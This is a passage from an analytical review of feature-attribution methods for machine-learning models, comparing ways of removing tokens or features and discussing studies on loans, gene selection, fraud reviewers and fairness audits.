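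### Random seeds and the mask symbol

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, wanted to explain individual predictions without training a new model for every test. They also thought the usual complaint about off-distribution inputs was incomplete, because for a given trained model, replacing the features is certainly what changed the output. A model trained on inputs like the altered one would be a different model.

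Hase and colleagues argue that explanations based on inputs unlike the training data are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. Someone who reads that a word mattered will assume that the model learned from data to treat the word as evidence. But the training data don't determine how the model responds to such inputs. Its response depends heavily on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning its tendencies before training.

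They illustrate this with BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text to guess words hidden behind a special mask symbol. Suppose we train BERT further to label single words from a dictionary as positive or negative, and then explain each label by replacing the word with the mask symbol. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask symbol alone, and no example in the dictionary specifies what that second output should be. If the model gives "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and gives the mask symbol 0.5 when trained with one random seed and 0.9 with another, the word's credit is 0.45 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

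This is a good reason to distrust the size of an attribution even when the attribution describes the model correctly. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the main experiments compare accuracy and explanation scores, not attributions for the same words across models with different seeds.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens:

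- Attention mask: leave the token in place but stop the rest of the network from reading it.
- Mask symbol: replace the token with the symbol that BERT used in its original training.
- Slicing out: delete the token and close the gap.
- Zero vector: replace the list of numbers that represents the token with zeros.
- Marginalising: have a language model fill the gap several times and average the classifier's predictions, which is a version of the conditional method.

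They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive. In SNLI, it judges how two sentences are related, for instance whether one follows from the other. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Since the same share of tokens is missing in every case, they took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the altered inputs were further from the training data.

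The attention mask and the mask symbol did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, BERT was up to 10.5 points less accurate with the zero vector than with the mask symbol. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, although it was the only method designed to produce realistic text.

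That last result is probably weak evidence about realism. If a language model replaces most of the words in a negative review, it may well write a convincing positive one. The classifier then gives the right answer for the new text, but the test counts it as an error. The comparison was also uneven. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random sets of removed tokens for the other methods, but used only one set for marginalising because it was slow.

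### Training with words removed

Even the best replacement still produced inputs that the classifiers had not learned to handle, so Hase and colleagues changed the training. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every text in a training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. On SNLI, it made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

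They then trained ten ordinary and ten changed BERT models on each of six datasets and explained their predictions on 500 test texts per dataset. The explanations were sets of important words, not Shapley values. The best method for finding these sets was a search that starts from ten random sets and keeps any change that improves the score. The last two columns show how many percentage points of confidence the model lost when they removed the words this search selected, averaged over removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

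| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, changed | Confidence lost, ordinary | Confidence lost, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 | 56.31 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 | 37.72 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 | 39.95 | 26.96 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 | 56.28 | 49.25 |

Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average and by 1.5 at most. The deletion scores changed much more. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the selected words lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 73 points and the changed model's by 48.

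The SNLI results hardly changed in this table, but they did in the opposite test, which keeps only the selected words. In that test, the best fragments the search found raised the ordinary model's confidence 1.65 points above its level on the full text, but lowered the changed model's confidence by 14.16 points. Hase and colleagues think that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1, so high scores for ordinary models partly reflect the damage to the input. This seems plausible, but the two columns describe different models. A model trained on fragments may also have learned to rely on more of the words, so that losing a few matters less.

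This kind of training also changes what an attribution measures. Like a surrogate, a model that has learned well from randomly chosen fragments approximates a conditional value function, but it averages labels rather than another model's outputs. In the example of two equal features, suppose the label is 1 for (1,1) and 0 for (0,0). A model trained with gaps learns to output 1 when it sees only $x_2=1$, so each feature gets 0.25. The credit for $x_2$ no longer goes to an unused feature, because the model has learned to use $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is missing. With sparse data, the model could also memorise which label goes with a rare word, as a surrogate can.

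Training a model on inputs with missing features prepares it for such inputs, but it also produces a different model. An auditor who has to explain why a bank's existing model refused someone last year can't explain a retrained model instead. Training a separate surrogate and leaving the original model unchanged avoids this problem. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that their training removes all influence of the random seed and the prior.

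### Filling gaps for language models

Unlike BERT, which has a mask symbol, most current language models learn only to predict the next token, and their training includes no symbol for a missing word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested how unusual altered film reviews are under Gemma-2b, a small model of this type. They counted a text as off-distribution if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the original reviews. The table gives the percentage of altered texts that were off-distribution for a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. Each column shows a different attribution method used to choose which tokens to replace.

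| Replacement | Gradient size | Erasing one token at a time | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the tokens | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Symbol for an unknown word | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask symbol | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Set attention to zero | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| New words from a 1.4-billion-parameter model | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The mask symbol, one of the two best choices for BERT, was among the worst here. For a version of Gemma trained to classify the reviews, all the percentages were below 2.5%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that this version is less sensitive to damaged text. But the figure for the mask symbol was at most 0.5%, lower than the 1% of original reviews that exceed the limit by definition, so the measure may instead be poor at detecting damage in that model.

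They also replaced the usual deletion test with one in which a second language model rewrites the tokens with the most credit to change the classifier's answer. The score is the share of tokens it needs to rewrite, up to a limit of 50%. In one comparison on 200 reviews, using the version of Gemma trained on the task, the score was 33.5% for tokens chosen by gradient size, 44.1% for KernelSHAP and 44.6% for random choice, so KernelSHAP was hardly better than chance. This test keeps the text fluent, but the score also depends on how well the second model rewrites.

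Lu studied a different problem, in which a replacement word can itself push the output in one direction. BERT classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One conditional draw gave "practice is fun but brief", with a 0.51 probability of being negative. Putting "plot" back lowered this to 0.03, so "plot" got a contribution of −0.48 from this draw. Lu regards this as misleading because "plot" ranks second among the words that support the negative label in the ranking Lu takes as correct. Lu selected that ranking by running deletion-style tests on rankings that researchers had suggested, so it isn't an independent ground truth.

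Lu's remedy is to give less weight to replacement words that suggest a particular label. For each sampled order, the contribution of word $x_i$ becomes

$$f(x_S,x_i,x')-\hat H(x_i')\,f(x_S,x_i',x')$$

where $x_i'$ is the replacement for the word, $x'$ stands for the other replacements, and $\hat H(x_i')$ measures how undecided the label is given $x_i'$ alone. It is 1 if all labels are equally likely and 0 if one label is certain.

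Lu tested this on BERT and RoBERTa with five datasets covering sentiment, relations between sentences, topics and users' requests. The weighting improved both random and conditional fill-ins throughout the main BERT comparison, and weighted random fill-ins did best overall. Without weighting, random fill-ins beat conditional ones on three of the datasets, including SST-2. Conditional fill-ins improved considerably when the model that writes them was trained on text from the same datasets, so part of their disadvantage came from that model's poor fit to the subject matter.

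These results come from deletion tests that replaced the top 10% to 50% of words with padding, so they have the fault described earlier. The formula is also flawed because it multiplies only the second term by the weight. If a classifier ignores the text and always gives the predicted label a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.47 and every word gets a credit of $0.9-0.47\times0.9=0.48$, although no word has any effect. The credits for a five-word review would add up to 2.4 instead of zero.

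Recent methods represent missing text differently. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses the mask symbol in one comparison with Shapley values and a blank space in another. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains language models that read table rows as text. Removing the "5" from "Age: 50" would leave an age of 0, so it omits the feature's name and value together. The prompt stays readable, but whether a model treats the omitted feature as unknown still depends on its training. *llmSHAP* (2025) computes Shapley values for parts of a prompt and notes that language models' outputs are usually partly random. The same partial prompt can produce different answers on two runs, so a sentence with no effect can get credit by chance, and some of the Shapley axioms can fail.

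The quantitative experiments on fill-in values used BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma-2b, all tiny by current standards. Lu also used GPT-4, but only to rank words for comparison, not as a model to be explained. No comparable test on the largest current models appears to have been published. Many of these are available only through a service that accepts text, so an outside analyst can delete or rewrite words but can't switch off the model's attention to them.

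A developer can train a model with a mask symbol from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them, so inputs with missing tokens resemble its training data. To score an input token, one replaces it with the mask symbol and records the drop in the model's score for the output token (before conversion to a probability).

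This method removes one token at a time, so it doesn't compute a Shapley value. If a prompt states the same fact twice, hiding either statement may change nothing, and both can get a score near zero. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't isolate the effect of training with masks, because the model also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts and used less computing power than the other models.

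## Studies of applied use and of people who read the explanations

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing attributions with something a researcher can calculate, such as an exact conditional value or the fall in a model's output after deleting words. Someone who reads an attribution to make a decision may never notice differences on these measures. Four studies come closer to testing whether the choice of method matters in use, though only one showed explanations to people.

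Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the user's purpose should decide between interventional attribution, which they call "true to the model", and conditional attribution, which they call "true to the data". They ran one experiment for each purpose.

### Lowering a loan applicant's risk

They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once with the interventional method and once with the conditional method. They then worked down each ranking, setting up to ten features to their average values, one after another, and recorded the predicted risk after each change. A good explanation should rank highest the features that lower the predicted risk most when set to their averages.

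The risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. Chen and colleagues plot this result as curves and give no number for the difference. The benefit varied widely between applicants, because those already close to average or at low risk had little to gain.

In this test, the interventional ranking was certain to do at least as well as any other at every step, whatever the data, because the model was a logistic regression. Such a model is linear in the log odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. On that scale, a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, and setting the feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly this amount. The interventional ranking therefore lists the changes from most to least helpful. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation.

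Suppose a model's log odds equal an applicant's debt, and the model ignores the number of credit cards. Both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For an applicant with a debt of 1 and a card count of 1.5, interventional attribution gives 1 to debt and 0 to cards, while conditional attribution gives 0.4 to debt and 0.6 to cards. An applicant who followed the conditional ranking would start by closing card accounts, which would not change her score.

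So the experiment is better read as an illustration of the algebra than as evidence about lending. It also involved no applicants, and few people could change a feature to its average value when asked. Nobody could change their age.

### Finding the genes behind a drug response

To test the other purpose, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They trained a lasso regression on the simulated responses and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions.

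A random ranking would place, on average, four of the 40 genes in its top 100. Both methods did better than random, and the conditional ranking had found more of the true genes than the interventional one at each position in the list. (These results, too, appear only as curves.) The conditional ranking did better because lasso tends to keep one gene from a group of correlated genes and drop the others. If it keeps the wrong one, interventional attribution gives the true gene zero, whereas conditional attribution gives it part of the credit.

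Unlike the loan test, this one did not use either method's own answer as the measure of success. But conditional attribution's advantage depends on lasso. Chen and colleagues also trained an elastic net, which shares coefficients among correlated features, and interventional attribution then recovered more of the true genes than it had with lasso. They describe lasso with conditional attribution and elastic net with interventional attribution as about equally effective. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. A biologist could reasonably conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of attribution method.

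A third example uses real outcomes and has no correct answer to compare the attributions with. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, conditional attribution gave it credit and the other features became relatively less important, although the model was the same.

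The two main experiments show that different purposes can favor different methods, so no single method is always right. They give the thesis little support beyond that. Both used linear models, so they don't test how well interventional attribution works in more flexible models, where unrealistic inputs can distort the results.

### Reasons that applicants can't act on

Lenders in the United States must tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies commonly choose these reasons by running SHAP or LIME (which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for inputs near the one being explained) and listing the features with the highest scores. One aim of the rule is to show people how they could get a different decision, and Cheon and colleagues tested whether the lists can do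 this.

They trained logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models (a type of boosted tree model) on three public lending datasets. For each applicant a model rejected, they listed the four features with the highest scores, following official guidance on how many reasons to give. They then reran the model with every permitted change to each of these features. The only limits on the changes were indisputable ones. For example, people can't change their age at will, and adding a year to someone's account history also makes them a year older.

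In one case, SHAP's four reasons were a history of late payment, credit utilisation, age and number of dependents. The applicant couldn't change three of these, and no change to the fourth would have led to approval. A change in monthly income or in the number of credit lines could have, but SHAP listed neither.

The table gives the percentage of refused applicants whose list contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself. The last column gives the percentage for whom no such feature existed, so even an ideal list could not have included one.

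| Dataset and model | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only | Ideal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 77.3% | 70.3% | 59.0% |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 82.3% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 100% | 65.1% | 25.8% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 99.1% | 67.3% | 31.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 46.8% | 33.1% | 27.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 43.3% | 30.6% | 24.0% |

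The SHAP figures alone overstate how badly attribution performs. On the home equity data, most of the failures were unavoidable, because the applicants would have had to change several features at once or had no way to be approved. On the German data, nearly three quarters of the lists failed although a better one was possible. Only nine of the 36 features in that dataset can change, so a ranking that ignores this will often fill all four places with fixed features. Removing the fixed features helped, but about two thirds of the lists still contained no useful features.

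Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead. For feature $j$ it is

$$\mu_j(x)=P\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\;\big|\;a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

where $A_j(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to that feature, including their knock-on effects on others. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. She would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0.

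By construction, lists built from this score contained only features that could reverse the decision, partly because the method gives no list to applicants whom no single change would help. With logistic regression on the home equity data, it produced a list for 41% of those refused. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning the others that they would need to change several features together, or reporting to developers and regulators that these applicants cannot change the decision.

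Changing a feature may be poor advice even if it can reverse a decision. Cheon and colleagues repeated the analysis with XGBoost on a version of the Give Me Some Credit data that kept exact amounts instead of grouping them. One applicant, who was using 99% of her available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less. In 94% of SHAP's lists, no feature met all three of these conditions: changing it alone could reverse the decision, the change kept working beyond some threshold, and it was in the direction people would expect. Even with a responsiveness score adapted to these conditions, 68% of applicants had no such feature. For these applicants, the problem lies mostly in the model, and a better explanation can only reveal it.

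The study mainly compares responsiveness scores with the existing tools, so it doesn't show whether interventional or conditional attribution would serve applicants better. But another of its examples shows why switching between the two may not help. The model approves people under 60 who have at least $60,000 in savings and refuses everyone else. In the example's data, 40 of 160 people meet both conditions, so the average output is 0.25. For a person over 60 with less than $60,000, knowing either her age or her savings brings the expected output down to 0, so both methods give each feature −0.125. Her savings receive half of the attribution, although the model would refuse her however much she saved. Both methods explain the difference between her output and the average, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that this is a separate question from what she could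 change.

Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know all the constraints on what real applicants can change, so the scores are upper bounds. No applicants took part, so the study can't show what people would do with either kind of list.

### Fraud reviewers and their confidence

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports the only one of the four studies with human readers. Its seven authors come from the University of Porto and Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and five of them list Feedzai as an affiliation. They recruited 37 people, who reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets: maternal health, German credit, home equity loans, incomes and Feedzai's own card-payment data. Two kinds of model supplied the risk scores.

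For each case, a reviewer saw the model's score and could inspect the feature values. Most cases also had a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with a short sentence for each, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The reviewer decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. Without telling the reviewers, the researchers varied which of eight Shapley variants produced the bars, while keeping the layout the same. They included cases with no explanation as a control.

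The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no change. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, the odds of a correct decision are 80 to 20, or 4. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise the odds to 6, so reviewers would be right 86% of the time. For accuracy and confidence, the baseline is no explanation. Clarity can't be compared this way, so its baseline is the average explanation. The statistical model adjusts for differences between reviewers, datasets and the difficulty of cases.

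| Source of the unknown values | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Feature averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform over a range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Other rows (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature separately, from its own distribution | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Altered cases that reach a target output | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
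| Rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy. Conditional attributions left it practically unchanged, at 0.99, but raised confidence more than any other variant, with an odds ratio of 1.58. If reviewers were strongly confident in half of the reviews without an explanation, that share would rise to 61% with conditional attributions. Interventional attributions had no clear effect on confidence.

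The researchers see a serious risk of automation bias here, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. Their results are consistent with it, but they don't report whether the reviewers followed the model more often when it was wrong, which would be a direct test. The study also can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy. The standard error for conditional attribution was 0.19, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time without help, that range corresponds to an accuracy between 73% and 85%.

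It is unclear why conditional attributions make people more confident. They were the least concentrated of the eight variants, and across all cases, people were less confident when the credit was concentrated on a few features. Perhaps people treat several sizeable bars as several pieces of evidence, although the bars may largely repeat the same information if the features are correlated.

Reviewers found the explanations clearest when the method drew each unknown feature separately, although its queries are even less realistic than those of ordinary interventional attribution. The reviewers never saw the queries, so they could hardly have taken this into account. The difference in clarity may also be partly chance, since the two variants ranked features similarly and their clarity ratios were 1.52 (standard error 0.19) for separate draws and 1.18 (standard error 0.14) for ordinary interventional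 attribution.

The rise in confidence with conditional attribution came from explanations that often put a different feature first than the method itself would have. The study estimated conditional attributions by sampling rows with weights that depended on their proximity to the case, so the estimates were smoothed, and it is uncertain how much smoothing is right. To make every variant fast enough for live use, the researchers then trained neural networks to predict the attributions directly. They describe the networks as highly faithful to a slower reference calculation, but for conditional attribution the network's top feature matched the reference's only 63% of the time on average, compared with 80% for interventional attribution.

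Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well, but most people who reviewed a given dataset said they knew nothing about its subject. The researchers note that results may differ for images and text, and that a controlled study can't show how analysts adapt over months of use. They also left out two remedies for unrealistic inputs, which therefore remain untested on people: causal Shapley values and the method that restricts queries to plausible inputs. They considered these too slow for live systems or too dependent on causal assumptions.

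The size of the model's error mattered much more than the kind of explanation. Each additional unit on the study's scale of model error multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.19. The usual automatic measures of explanation quality were also of little use. For instance, higher scores on tests that remove or restore features were not associated with greater clarity or confidence.

### An audit in which the choice made no difference

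An auditor may feed attributions to another program instead of reading them. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) uses them this way to check whether a model treats two groups alike. Comparing only the model's outputs can miss a difference. In one example, a model adds two features. The first averages 2 in one group and −2 in the other, and the second does the reverse, so both groups receive the same distribution of scores even though each feature contributes differently in the two groups.

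Their audit works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for a set of people, leaving out the protected attribute.
2. Train a second model, the detector, to guess each person's group from the attributions alone.
3. Test the detector on new people. If it does better than chance, the model isn't treating the groups alike.

They measure success by the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

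To see whether the type of attribution matters, they ran the audit with both types on US census data, for models that predicted income, employment, moving house and travel time. The two groups were people recorded as White and people recorded as Other. For income, the detector's AUC was 0.736438 with interventional attributions and 0.736439 with conditional ones. For employment it was 0.747923 with both, and for moving house the values again differed only in the sixth decimal place. Ferrara (2026), *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, reprints the study and so isn't a second result.

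Such close agreement looks like strong evidence that the choice is unimportant, but the design nearly guaranteed it. Both the models and the detector were linear. For the model $f=x_1+x_2$ with two normal features of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the conditional attributions satisfy

$$\phi_1+\phi_2=x_1+x_2,\qquad \phi_1-\phi_2=(1+\rho)(x_1-x_2)$$

when both features have mean 0. A linear detector can add and subtract its inputs, so it can recover $x_1$ and $x_2$ from these attributions just as it can from the interventional ones. It has the same information in both cases and should reach practically the same AUC, even if the two sets of attributions look quite different to a person. Mougan and colleagues also found negligible differences in the detector's coefficients, which suggests that in these data the attributions themselves were similar.

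The choice between interventional and conditional attributions can matter even for a linear model if the model leaves out a feature. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, which has the same distribution in both groups, and leaves out a neighborhood score that is correlated with income and differs between the groups. Interventional attributions give the neighborhood score zero, so the detector can do no better than chance. Conditional attributions give it credit in proportion to its value, so the detector can tell the groups apart, and the audit reports unequal treatment even though the model uses nothing related to group membership.

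Conditional attribution can also miss a real difference if the auditor looks only at the protected attribute's own credit. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses $x_1$, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The protected attribute is $x_1^2$. The group with the value 4 gets more extreme scores than the group with the value 1, so the outputs depend on the attribute. But the average of $x_1$ is zero in both groups, so knowing someone's group doesn't change the expected output. The attribute gets zero credit under both interventional and conditional attribution. This limits the argument that conditional credit will reveal a lender's indirect reliance on race, because the credit reflects only differences in average output.

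### What a test of sparse data would need

None of the four studies isolates sparse data as a cause of bad decisions. Chen and colleagues' gene experiment probably came closest to having too little data, because 1,000 genes have about 500,000 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate accurately from a typical number of patients. Conditional attribution still gave the better ranking with lasso. But the number of patients was fixed, so the experiment can't show how much better conditional attribution would have done with more.

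In the fraud study, the training sets ranged from 800 rows for German credit to 998,300 for incomes, but the odds ratios pool the datasets, so they don't show whether training set size affected the results. Even separate results would be hard to interpret, because the datasets also differ in subject, number of features and difficulty. Cheon and colleagues didn't compare conditional attribution with anything, and the census audit used a linear formula that needs only means and covariances.

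A direct test could keep the model and the cases fixed and remove rows only from the data used to estimate the attributions. Reviewers would see explanations for unusual cases, some estimated from many similar rows and others from very few, and the researchers would compare the reviewers' decisions. The model must stay fixed because models tend to make more mistakes on unusual cases, and model error had a large effect on the fraud reviewers. If the model were also retrained on fewer rows, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of a bad explanation from that of a bad prediction.
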